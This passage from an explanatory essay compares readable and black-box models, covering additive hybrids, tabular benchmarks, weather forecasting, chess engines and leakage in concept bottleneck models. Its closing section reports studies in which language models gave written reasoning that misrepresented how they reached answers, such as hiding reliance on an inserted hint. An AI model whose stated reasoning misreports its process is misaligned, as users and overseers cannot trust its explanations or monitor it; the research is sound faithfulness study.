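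On the crime data, an additive model trained alone had an error of only 0.091, so readable effects could have explained almost everything. PIE's readable part, used without the black-box crust, had an error of 0.778. The crust had learned effects that the readable part could have captured, just as a network can learn part of the spring's slope. Wang and colleagues chose the strength of both penalties by predictive accuracy, which does not determine how to divide the effects between the two parts.

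This also means the crust may contain more than interactions. The trees receive the same inputs as the readable part, so some of the patient's 0.4 could be a further effect of her age. If a doctor deleted the asthma term, the black box might still subtract something for asthma, and it could learn more of the pattern if the hospital retrained the model.

Shortening the readable part can reduce how much of the prediction it explains. When Wang and colleagues allowed at most eight inputs to have readable effects, the errors barely changed, but the readable share fell on four data sets.

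The researchers also asked 57 students on analytics-related courses to rate how easy several models were to understand. A PIE model with six readable effects and a crust that made up 10% of the prediction scored almost as well as a linear model with seven inputs, and better than one with 14. Ratings fell when the crust's share was 40%, and some students called that model "vague and not as trustworthy". These ratings show only how clear the models seemed, because the survey did not test whether anyone used them well. The journal version, *PIE—Partially Interpretable Estimators with Refinement* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also lets users limit the number of readable effects to suit their field.

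### Where addition works and where it does not

Adding a correction works best when people trust a theory but know it is incomplete, and when data are scarce. Yin and colleagues trained their pendulum models on only 25 short simulated swings. A network alone forecast poorly, but combining the frictionless equation with a network that corrected it worked well because the network had much less to learn. If data are plentiful and nobody needs to interpret the theory, the theory may add little.

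People who want to interpret the theory's numbers need evidence for them besides good predictions, such as separate measurements. They could also rearrange the model to put the theory last. For instance, a network could estimate a pendulum's friction from a video, and the written equation could then predict the pendulum's motion. Takeishi and Kalousis point out that such a model cannot bypass the theory. But this design only works if the equation has a place for whatever is missing.

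Addition is also risky when the readable part is a rule for making decisions. Suppose the hospital trained a network to add a correction to its doctors' points score. A patient with 5 points should get a bed, but a correction of −2.5 would bring her total below the threshold of 3 and send her home. Penalizing the average size of the corrections would not prevent a large one for a particular patient. The hospital could limit every correction to 1 point in either direction. Patients with 4 points or more would then always get a bed, those with 0 or 1 would always go home, and the network could change the advice only for patients with 2 or 3.

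## Whether readable components cost accuracy

Limiting the network's correction to 1 point protects the hospital's patients from its worst mistakes, but it also blocks some good corrections. If the network has correctly learned that a patient with 5 points can safely go home, the tool will still admit her. Any fixed structure has this drawback, but it can also make a model more accurate, because a model that starts with roughly the right form has less to learn from data.

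### Why the answer varies

Apart from noise that nobody can predict, a model's expected error has two sources. One is a wrong form, such as a straight line where the truth is a curve, and more data will not fix it. The other is imprecise estimates, which improve as the number of training cases $n$ grows. Suppose that a structured model and a flexible one have these expected errors:

$$E_{\text{structured}} = 4 + \frac{100}{n} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{flexible}} = \frac{2000}{n}$$

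The structured model has a permanent error of 4 because its form is wrong. The flexible model can represent the truth exactly, so it has no permanent error, but it has 20 times as many weights to estimate. In linear regression, the error from imprecise estimates is roughly the noise variance times the number of weights, divided by $n$. With a noise variance of 10, this error is about $100/n$ for a model with 10 weights and $2000/n$ for a model with 200.

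| Training cases | Structured model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4.40 | 8.00 |
| 475 | 4.21 | 4.21 |
| 1,000 | 4.10 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 4.01 | 0.20 |

The errors are equal when $4 = 1900/n$, so the flexible model wins above 475 cases. If experts improved the structure and cut its permanent error from 4 to 1, the flexible model would need more than 1,900 cases to win. If the structure were exactly right, the flexible model would never catch up. One study with 300 patients and another with 30,000 could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same two methods, and both could be right. (The coverage bound for hybrid rules uses the same idea, that simple models need fewer cases.)

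*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) shows both effects. It presents two versions of a compact readable classifier and measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On three small medical data sets, with 155, 303 and 768 patients, the better of the two versions beat every other method in the test, including black boxes, by 0.005 to 0.01 AUC.

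On one artificial data set, the outcome depended on a remainder calculated from two inputs (modular arithmetic). Two readable versions of the model were tested. The first could combine two inputs only by multiplying, adding or subtracting them, and its AUC was 0.710. The second could use any combination of ranges, such as "the first input is low and the second is high", and its AUC was 0.997. Because both versions were readable, the first version's lower accuracy came from the wrong choice of form, not from readability.

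### Tables of data

Most hospital, bank and customer records are tables, with a row for each case and a column for each input. The strongest conventional black boxes for tables are boosted trees, such as the widely used XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. They sum the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The closest readable method is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the additive model whose effects people can view as graphs.

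Krishnamoorthy compared the methods on 24 real data sets about credit, marketing, health and prices, all with yes-or-no outcomes. Each of five rounds used a search within four-fifths of the data to choose every method's settings, then tested the methods on the remaining fifth. RuleFit, another compact method, extracts rules from decision trees and combines the rules in a weighted sum.

| Method | Mean AUC | Average number of parts to inspect |
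|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 3,051 |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 133 |
| Krishnamoorthy's second version | 0.9002 | 140 |
| Krishnamoorthy's first version | 0.8980 | 134 |

The EBM lost almost no accuracy, as Rudin would expect where the Rashomon set is large. The compact methods lost about 0.01, so in this test the loss came from making the model small. The number of parts is only a rough guide to how hard a model is to read. An EBM's parts are lookup-table entries, and a person can read hundreds of them at once as a curve, whereas a single RuleFit rule may contain three or four conditions.

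Other comparisons are less favourable to EBMs. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 methods on 51 data sets, selected from 1,053 because they represented real prediction tasks. The settings tried for the EBM came from its developers. *TabArena* ranks methods by Elo, a chess rating system in which a method with a 400-point lead should win about 10 comparisons for each one it loses. *xRFM* (2025) gives ratings in the same format. Each method in the table is a weighted combination of several tuned versions, and the last column measures how far its error is from the best method's on each data set.

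| Method | Elo | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1441 | 11.1% |
| TabPFNv2 | 1419 | 13.8% |
| LightGBM | 1418 | 13.6% |
| XGBoost | 1377 | 14.0% |
| EBM | 1168 | 24.6% |

CatBoost's lead of 273 Elo points means it should beat the EBM in about 83% of comparisons. Elo counts wins but ignores their margins, so many narrow losses can give a method a poor rating. The last column does measure margins, and the EBM is well behind there too. Part of the difference from Krishnamoorthy's results may be due to the data. Erickson and colleagues also include numerical predictions and data sets with up to 250,000 training cases, where a flexible model has more to gain.

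Whether a readable model is less accurate also depends on the kind of problem. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) reports that EBMs did worse than random forests and boosted trees on data about wine quality, obesity and air quality, where the outcome depends on combinations of several inputs. In another test, boosted trees quickly began to fit noise, and the EBMs did better.

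TabPFNv2, in the table above, is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of other tables. It takes the hospital's whole training table as input and predicts outcomes for new patients without changing its parameters. Training on other tables could remove much of a structured model's advantage on small data sets. In the example with invented numbers, if it cut the flexible model's error from $2000/n$ to $600/n$, the flexible model would overtake the structured model at 125 cases instead of 475.

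Recent results suggest that tabular foundation models are now often the most accurate models for tabular data. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares a version of TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 data sets and reports average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost (95% interval for the difference, 0.010 to 0.047). In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default data sets.

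The broadest test, *Beyond IID* (2026), covers 142 data sets. Foundation models were clearly best on half of them and tied for best on another 20%. They fell behind when there were more than 100,000 training rows, and when test cases came from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. Several of the researchers helped develop the foundation models in the test, and some work for a company that sells one. The benchmark includes linear models but no EBM, so it does not directly measure how much accuracy a readable model would lose.

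For a hospital with a few thousand patients, an EBM may be as accurate as boosted trees but less accurate than a foundation model. Rudin proposed comparing readable models with the best available black box, which has since become harder to match.

### Weather

Physical weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid and repeatedly calculate how air, heat and moisture move between cells. The dynamical core solves the equations for this movement. Clouds and turbulence are often smaller than a grid cell, so scientists add approximate formulas, called parameterizations, for their average effect.

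NeuralGCM, which Google researchers introduced in 2024, keeps a physical core and replaces the approximate formulas with a neural network. As Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity*, the whole model is differentiable. A training algorithm can therefore trace a forecast's error back through the physical equations and calculate how to adjust the network. The design is a version of combining by addition, with the network inside the equations.

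Wholly learned weather systems predict the next state of the atmosphere from previous ones, without using physical equations. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its GraphCast system beat the main physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. In 2024, it reported that GenCast, which produces many possible forecasts to show their uncertainty, beat the Centre's equivalent system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. In February 2025, the Centre began running its own learned system alongside its physical model.

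In its developers' tests, NeuralGCM was competitive with the best learned systems for forecasts of one to ten days. Its core of physical equations therefore reduced accuracy little, but did not give the hybrid a clear lead. The comparison does not isolate the core's effect, because the systems also differ in their networks, training and grid size. For forecasts a few days ahead, scientists have decades of global records, from which a flexible model can learn much of what the equations would provide.

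Those records rely partly on human knowledge. Observations since 1979 don't cover every point of the atmosphere, so forecasters use a physical model to combine them into a complete picture of temperature and wind. GraphCast and GenCast learned from the result, and they need a similar picture of today's atmosphere to start each forecast.

The case for using equations is stronger in climate research, where scientists want to know about conditions that are missing from the records. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) tests NeuralGCM on three kinds of problem. The model simulated storms outside the tropics about as well as physical models, although it overestimated their extent. When the researchers gave it the sea temperatures of an El Niño, it reproduced the distant effects on the weather but not how those effects change with the strength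 of the warming. When they warmed all the oceans equally, its results for the upper atmosphere differed from those of the physical models.

No observations exist for a uniformly warmer ocean, so this last difference does not prove that NeuralGCM is wrong. But its developers had warned that it does not extrapolate to substantially different climates. A correct core cannot prevent this, because the network still has to predict how clouds behave in conditions it was not trained on.

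As of October 2026, learned systems have matched or overtaken physical models for forecasts up to about two weeks ahead, while researchers are still pursuing hybrids for climate. According to the review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), hybrid models typically keep the dynamical core and replace selected processes. NeuralGCM can learn directly from satellite measurements of rain, whose daily pattern conventional models still reproduce poorly. The review also describes the climate model ICON-A, in which an algorithm found a new equation for one process. The equation helped only after researchers readjusted it together with the model's existing formulas. Scientists may have tuned the old formulas to cancel one another's errors, so improving only one could make the whole model worse.

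### Chess

Chess offers a cleaner test because developers can replace one component, leave the rest alone and play tens of thousands of games. Stockfish, a free program and one of the strongest in the world, has two main components. The search explores possible moves and replies, and the evaluation scores each position where the search stops.

The search works backwards from those scores, assuming that each player will choose the best move available. It can also skip moves that cannot change the result. Suppose White has a move that guarantees an equal position, and the search then finds that a second move lets Black win a knight for nothing. It does not need to examine Black's other replies to the second move, because White would prefer the first.

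For years, the evaluation was a formula that experts had written and tuned. Like the hospital's points score, but on a much larger scale, it gave points for features such as material and the safety of the king. In August 2020, the developers added a neural network as an alternative. They had trained it on millions of positions, using scores from a search of moderate depth. After a typical move, the program recalculates only part of the network, so the evaluation is fast enough to use millions of times in a search.

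Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a 60,000-game match between a version of the chess program that evaluates positions with a neural network and one that uses a hand-written formula. The network version won 24,193 games and lost 8,543, a gain of 92.8 Elo points with a margin of error of 2.1. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares the two by how much search they need. To play as well as Leela Chess Zero, a rival program, Stockfish had to examine about 81,000 positions with the network or about 4,100,000 with the formula, so making up for the formula's worse evaluation took about 50 times as much search.

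The developers kept the old formula for several releases, hoping it would provide ideas for the network or the search, but it did not. By then, the program used the formula only for positions that one side had almost won, where its speed mattered more than the network's accuracy. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* reports three tests of 100,000 games each, in which deleting the formula weakened the program by between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo points. The developers decided that the formula's benefit was too small to justify maintaining about a quarter of the program's code, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the formula.

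Stockfish has kept its hand-written search, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) says that its core algorithm is still largely the same as that of earlier search-based programs. Search also helps programs that learned chess by playing themselves. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes one whose rating rose from 1,658 when its network chose moves directly to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a large network trained to imitate Stockfish without any search. It played very well, but not as well as Stockfish.

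Stockfish's kind of search may not be the best. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that one rating list from April 2026 gives Stockfish 3,652 points and Leela 3,444, so Stockfish should score about 77% against Leela. But *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela, with a new network, finished ahead of Stockfish and the other entrants in several elite tournaments. Leela uses a different search, in which a network suggests which moves to explore. People wrote that search too, so the case for a written search does not depend on which program wins.

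These results fit Sutton's claim that search and learning make the best use of growing computing power. They also illustrate the error comparison when data is plentiful. A chess program can produce as many training positions as its developers have time for, and Stockfish 19 learned from hundreds of billions. With that much data, a formula with even a small permanent error will be less accurate than a learned component.

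Stockfish's developers still add chess knowledge to the program, but now through the network's inputs. Version 18 added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added inputs about pairs of pawns. The developers chose these inputs, and training determined how much each one matters. Each release was up to about 45 Elo points stronger than the previous one, though other changes also contributed.

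### Choosing variables and combining them

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes found a similar division of labour in human judgement. He compared experts' predictions with simple sums of numerical inputs. A researcher chooses inputs that experts consider relevant, rescales them to vary by similar amounts, makes sure that higher values always favour the outcome, and adds them up with equal weights. Dawes called this model improper because nobody fits its weights to data.

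The table gives three of his examples. Each figure is the correlation between the predictions and the actual outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last column gives results for regression weights tested on cases the researchers had not used to fit them.

| What people predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient had neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
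| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| How faculty would later rate graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges every time, and regression in two of the three examples. Dawes concluded that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. The formula for the structured model helps explain why equal weights do so well. Equal weights may be wrong, which adds a permanent error, but they don't have to be estimated, so their error has no $100/n$ term. When the inputs are correlated with one another, the permanent error is usually small, because different weights produce similar totals.

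In the first two examples, the judges worked from the same numbers as the models. In the third, an admissions committee read full application files, including letters of recommendation, yet predicted less accurately than the models, which used only test scores, grades and a rating of the student's college. But a clinician who meets a patient may notice something the data does not record, and Dawes's examples do not measure the value of such observations. Equal weights can also fail badly, as the art historians' untrained chart of building parts did in *Greybox XAI*.

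For the invented hospital, this suggests that the doctors' choice of fluid, blood oxygen, age and asthma probably matters more than the 2, 2, 1 and 1 points they assigned to them. If the hospital has only a few hundred records, the points may still be hard to improve on.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison that measures how much accuracy is lost to readability should give both models the same inputs. If a network uses the X-ray and a points score uses only the patient's chart, the difference in accuracy includes the value of the X-ray. The hospital could instead give a black box the same four findings as the score, to measure the accuracy lost by combining them in a simple sum. A separate test with the full X-ray would measure the accuracy lost by reducing it to one finding.

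Researchers should also put equal effort into tuning both models. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) includes an EBM in a comparison on 55 data sets but switches off its pairwise terms to save computing time, and notes that this may understate the EBM's performance. Tuning effort also affects how black boxes rank. In the benchmark by Erickson and colleagues, CatBoost came first with ordinary tuning, but three other methods overtook it when the researchers combined several tuned versions of each method.

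A small difference in accuracy means little without an uncertainty interval. Suppose the hospital tests two models on the same 1,000 patients and gets accuracies of 88% and 87%. Their predictions differ for 70 patients, of whom the first model classifies 40 correctly and the second 30. The difference is 10 patients, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{70} \approx 8.4$, so the 95% interval runs from about 6 patients in favour of the second model to 26 in favour of the first. If the second model is more readable, the hospital could choose it without clear evidence of losing accuracy, though a loss of up to 2.6 percentage points would remain possible.

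The test should also include data from a different setting if people will use the model there. *Beyond IID* compared two ways of splitting data sets with natural groups, one that divided the cases at random and one that kept whole groups out of training. The two splits gave rankings of the methods that agreed only moderately. About a quarter of the pairs of methods changed order on one data set, and about a fifth did on the other. A hospital network that plans to share one tool among ten sites should therefore train each candidate on some sites and test it on the rest.

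### Which human knowledge has kept its value

Human judgements about how much each factor should count have held up least well. Neural networks replaced the points that chess experts assigned for material and king safety, and they now compete with scientists' approximate formulas for clouds. In Dawes's examples, simple sums combined information better than experts did. Such judgements are still useful when there is too little data to estimate better ones, although foundation models may be making these cases rarer.

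Knowledge of which inputs matter seems to have lasted better, judging by the new inputs to Stockfish's network. So have procedures and laws that hold very widely. Searching through moves and replies remains useful however good the evaluation is, and the equations of motion still apply in a warmer climate. But a correct theory does not always improve predictions, since forecasters with decades of records can now predict next week's weather accurately without solving those equations.

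Most medical decisions have neither the plentiful data nor the quick, clear results of chess and short-range weather forecasting. Medical records can also omit something experts know, as the old pneumonia records did. The doctors' 1 point for asthma may be a crude guess at the size of the effect, but it has the right sign because they know why asthmatic patients survived.

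## Whether the readable part really governs the output

The doctors' 1 point for asthma helps patients only if the score determines who gets a bed and the findings it adds up mean what their names suggest. Either condition can fail without anyone noticing. Information can reach the output by a route that the score doesn't show, much as a network in an additive model can account for effects that the theory appears to explain. A finding can also enter the score under the right name but represent something else. In both cases, the pipeline looks coherent even though its learned part determines the output.

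### How a concept can carry hidden information

Suppose the hospital changes its tool so that the network reports opacity, a cloudy area on an X-ray that can be a sign of fluid, as a number between 0 and 1. The hospital also replaces the doctors' points with a formula fitted to old records. Some of the old X-rays came from intensive care, where patients were more likely to deteriorate, and the network has learned to recognise these X-rays. When a patient has an opacity, the network reports 0.9 if the X-ray came from intensive care and 0.7 otherwise.

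A doctor would read opacity values of 0.9 and 0.7 as "opacity present". But the formula might set the log-odds of deterioration to −16 + 20 × opacity, which gives a risk of about 88% at 0.9 and 12% at 0.7. All these patients have an opacity, and the formula separates them by ward, although anyone who follows the sum would see what appears to be evidence that opacity is dangerous. This problem is called leakage, which means that a concept's value carries information outside the concept's stated meaning.

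Leakage also spoils corrections. If the network gives a patient's opacity a value of 0.7 and a doctor confirms the opacity by changing the value to 1, the patient's estimated risk jumps from 12% to 98%, although the doctor has only agreed with the network. The doctors' original score accepts only a yes or a no, so it could not have used the difference between 0.7 and 0.9.

### The experiments that established leakage

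In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage can occur even when nothing in the training encourages it. They trained one network to recognise two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained a second to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two probabilities. The pictures for this second task included no 4s or 5s, so the true answer for both concepts was always no, and a classifier that used the true answers could only guess. The second network was right 69% of the time. A concept probability varies smoothly with the picture, so small differences between the probabilities still held information about what each digit looked like.

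In another experiment, the correct answer was yes if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were yes. The researchers trained a concept bottleneck model jointly but gave it labels for only two of the concepts. When those two agree, they determine the answer, and when they disagree, both answers are equally likely, so their true values alone allow at most 75% accuracy. The model exceeded 90% unless the researchers weighted the concepts heavily in training, because its values for the two labeled concepts also held information about the third. Adding an extra, unlabeled value to the bottleneck did not solve the problem, because it did not consistently capture the missing concept.

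In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the same knee X-rays as Koh and colleagues. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a predictor that received that concept's true value.

| Model | Typical error with one concept | Typical error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
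| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor with true concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The true value of a single concept predicts the grade poorly, but the joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, so its value for that concept must have carried much more information than the name suggested. The other two models performed more like the predictor that used true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only method that works as intended.

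The last column shows how easily leakage can go unnoticed. With all ten concepts, the predictor given the true values has much lower error than every model, so comparing errors would not reveal any leakage in the joint model, even though its training did no more to prevent leakage than it did with fewer concepts.

### Measuring leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. On the knees with all ten concepts, this measure would be zero. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, instead measure the extra information directly. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for a concept is

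$$\text{CTL} = \frac{R_{\text{network}} - R_{\text{true}}}{U}$$

Here $U$ is the uncertainty (entropy) about the outcome, $R_{\text{true}}$ is the part of it removed by the true concept, and $R_{\text{network}}$ is the part removed by the network's value. A negative result counts as zero. Suppose 100 of 200 patients have no opacity, and none of them deteriorates. Of the 100 with an opacity, the 50 in intensive care all deteriorate and the other 50 do not. Knowing whether a patient has an opacity removes about 38% of the uncertainty. The network's numbers remove all of it, because every patient with 0.9 deteriorates and nobody with 0.7 does. The CTL is therefore about 0.62. A second score, for interconcept leakage, measures how much more information two concepts carry about each other in the network's version than in the true labels.

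Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that scored alike on ordinary measures. On pictures of simple 3D shapes, two models identified nearly every concept and answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the concept values with the true ones, one model still did as well as a predictor trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The two leakage scores picked out the faulty model in each pair. Across eight data sets, the CTL's correlation with this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, which makes it a useful but imprecise warning.

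A low leakage score can also be misleading. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated both scores for four designs, and one scored almost zero because it predicted the answer from the image and ignored its concepts. Researchers could also miss a signal spread over many concepts, because they calculate the scores for only one or two at a time.

### Preventing leakage, or living with it

Parisini and colleagues traced leakage to several causes. One is too little weight on the concepts in joint training. Raising the weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and too much weight made the models perform poorly at their task. Another cause is an incomplete list of concepts, which increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept about the biopsy describes,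 so the network may encode signs of spread in its value for "tumour grade". A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for the wrong reason.

A third cause of leakage is a readable component that is too simple for the task. When the model had to use a weighted sum but the true relationship between concepts and answer was more complicated, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons. Training encoded the missing complexity in the concepts instead. A simple score can therefore make its inputs less trustworthy if developers train the network together with it.

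Parisini and colleagues advise developers to first train several predictors on the true concept labels. If even the most flexible predictor is inaccurate, and nobody can supply more concepts, they conclude that the task doesn't suit this kind of model.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) objects in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so this advice would rule out most uses. The paper argues that leakage can be benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out and the information about each concept stays in the value that a user corrects. To encourage this, developers add a penalty for wrong answers when all the concepts are set to their true values.

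Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts, 500 unnamed extra values and the new penalty identified 73.3%, and corrections still improved it. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 matched, about as many as between two leak-free models from different training runs. Without the penalty, only two matched.

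This is good evidence that the penalty keeps the named concepts in use, but weaker evidence that a person can understand the model's decisions, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The extra values, which nobody can read, must account for much of the 26-percentage-point gain.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, replied within months in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They prove that a correction can do unlimited harm even when a model meets one of the two conditions exactly and the other almost exactly. Suppose the hospital's network often misses opacities in X-rays from intensive care, and a side channel has learned to compensate by adding 2 points for those X-rays. If a doctor changes "no opacity" to "opacity", the tool adds 2 points for the finding and keeps the other 2, so it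 counts the same problem twice.

Verghese and colleagues found that the earlier penalty reduces harm when users correct every concept but does not reliably prevent it when they correct only some, as a busy doctor nearly always will. They added a second penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept makes the answer worse. Together, the two penalties substantially reduced how often corrections did harm and how much harm they did, without lowering accuracy.

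### Testing the components

The simplest test is to round every concept to yes or no and measure how much accuracy falls. A large fall suggests that the numbers encoded information beyond the concepts, but rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. Suppose the network estimates a 40% chance of fluid, and sending home a patient with fluid is ten times as bad as admitting one without it. The hospital should then admit anyone whose chance is above 1 in 11, yet rounding turns 40% into "no". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives an example where a classifier cannot detect one of the classes unless its input includes how uncertain the concepts are.

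Radiologists could help the hospital tell the two explanations apart. If they find an opacity in 70% of the images that score 0.7 and 90% of those that score 0.9, the scores reflect uncertainty. If they find one in nearly every image in both groups, the difference in scores must come from something else.

Another test is to change a concept and observe the output. According to Parisini and colleagues, an ordinary concept bottleneck that gets worse when people correct its concepts certainly leaks, but one that improves may leak too. They found an example of the latter in concept embedding models, which give each concept two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". The concept's score determines how the model mixes the two lists before the final step. Developers often include corrections in training, which can lead the network to put more information about the answer into whichever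 list matches the truth. A later correction selects that list, so accuracy rises partly because of that extra information. The researchers found this effect on two of five data sets.

Replacing a component with noise shows whether the output depends on it at all. The hospital could shuffle the opacity values among its patients. If the tool's accuracy barely changed, the tool would be largely ignoring the concept. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because shuffling destroys leaked information along with the concept. The hospital could then shuffle values only among patients who, according to radiologists, have an opacity. These patients all have the same finding, so a loss of accuracy would show that the tool was using something else in the values, possibly the ward or a legitimate detail such as the size of the opacity.

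Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model concepts with no meaning. Each concept split pictures of digits into two groups using a random formula on their pixels. With 100 such concepts, a classifier told odd digits from even ones with 92% accuracy, and it still reached 78% when it received only yes-or-no values. Rounding concept values to yes or no therefore does not end leakage, because enough yes-or-no answers can describe a picture in detail whatever the questions are. A useful check for developers is to compare a model's accuracy on meaningful concepts with its accuracy on the same number of random ones.

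Researchers can also check whether a concept responds to the right part of the input. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for the concept "wing pattern" and found that the whole bird affected the result, even in an independently trained model, though they warn that such maps may not suit these models. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, using the same bird photographs. When they covered the relevant part of the bird, the concept scores of a concept embedding model barely changed.

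In another experiment, models calculated each concept score from one small patch of the photograph. A separate classifier's accuracy at identifying species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, so much of the information about species had come from outside such patches. But some of these models still used the wrong patch, scoring concepts about the bird's body, wings and tail from its head.

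The hospital could cover the lungs in its X-rays and see whether the network still reports fluid. If it does, it must be using something outside the lungs. If it doesn't, the doctors still cannot be sure that it detects fluid, since networks have been able to identify an X-ray's source using only the lungs.

The most common test measures accuracy against expert labels for the concepts. The test is necessary, because findings that are often wrong are useless, but the two models of 3D shapes show that leakage can occur even when scores are perfect. The labels may also be a poor standard. Saralajew and colleagues found that the shared concept labels for each bird species match the labels for individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. A model that reported only what was visible would therefore score about 82%. A model could score 100% by recognising the species and looking up its features,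 so near-perfect concept accuracy on this data set is a reason for doubt.

Saralajew and colleagues also tried to identify the species from the individual labels alone. The best of three methods was right 37.5% of the time, compared with more than 70% for widely used concept models. The lower figure is only a rough guide to what the named concepts can support, because the labels are noisy (a single online worker described each photograph) and a network may detect gradations that a yes-or-no label misses. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat high accuracy on these photographs as proof that a model identifies species through its concepts.

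### Language models that write out their reasoning

A language model can write a series of steps before its answer, known as a chain of thought. The steps look like a readable component, and many developers treat them as one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, examined 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involve chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, a central claim depended on the written steps showing how the model reached its answer. The share was 14 out of 35 for papers on medical AI. (A language model sorted the papers, so the figures are approximate.)

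Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Replacing any step with its opposite must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the steps must include every important cause of the answer, and the reasoning should be sound. They treat soundness less strictly, because a chain of thought that faithfully reports flawed reasoning will contain the same flaws.

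Models can break these conditions in ways that are hard to spot. In one type of case, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and then, without comment, uses the correct value of 13 to find the perimeter. Some computation other than the written one must have produced the answer. In another, researchers traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it added 36 and 59 partly by looking up a stored pattern for numbers of about that size. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That is a correct method for addition, so only inspecting the network could show that the account was incomplete.

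Barez and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question. The models usually chose the suggested answer, although they would often have chosen differently without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not apply to current ones. Other researchers have cautioned that such tests can overstate the problem. An unmentioned hint shows that the written reasons are incomplete, but the steps the model wrote may still have contributed to the answer.

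Checking whether the steps are logical is different from testing whether they govern the output. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, note that most researchers use "faithfulness" to mean that the text is consistent with the question and with its own earlier steps, while others mean that it accurately represents the model's internal process. A model that worked backwards from a hint could produce text that is consistent but misrepresents how it reached the answer. Correct answers can also follow from bad steps. On one set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, the rate of invalid reasoning with a correct answer reached 51.8%.

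Barez and colleagues still recommend written reasoning for communicating with users and for monitoring models. They want developers to test its faithfulness and report the results when using it as an explanation.

### Why forcing the answer through the text is not enough

The hospital's score and a chain of thought both show steps leading to an answer, but their final stages receive different inputs. The score receives only four findings, so the advice cannot depend on information they leave out. A language model produces its answer from both the written steps and the original question, so it can use anything in the question, including a hint, even if the steps don't mention it. If the model writes its reasons after the answer, they cannot have caused it. The TED method's reason codes have a similar weakness.

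A designer can make a system base its answer on readable text by dividing the work between two models. One could read a patient's records and write a summary, and the other could give advice from the summary alone. If a doctor deleted the only sentence about the patient's asthma, the second model would have no other source for that information.

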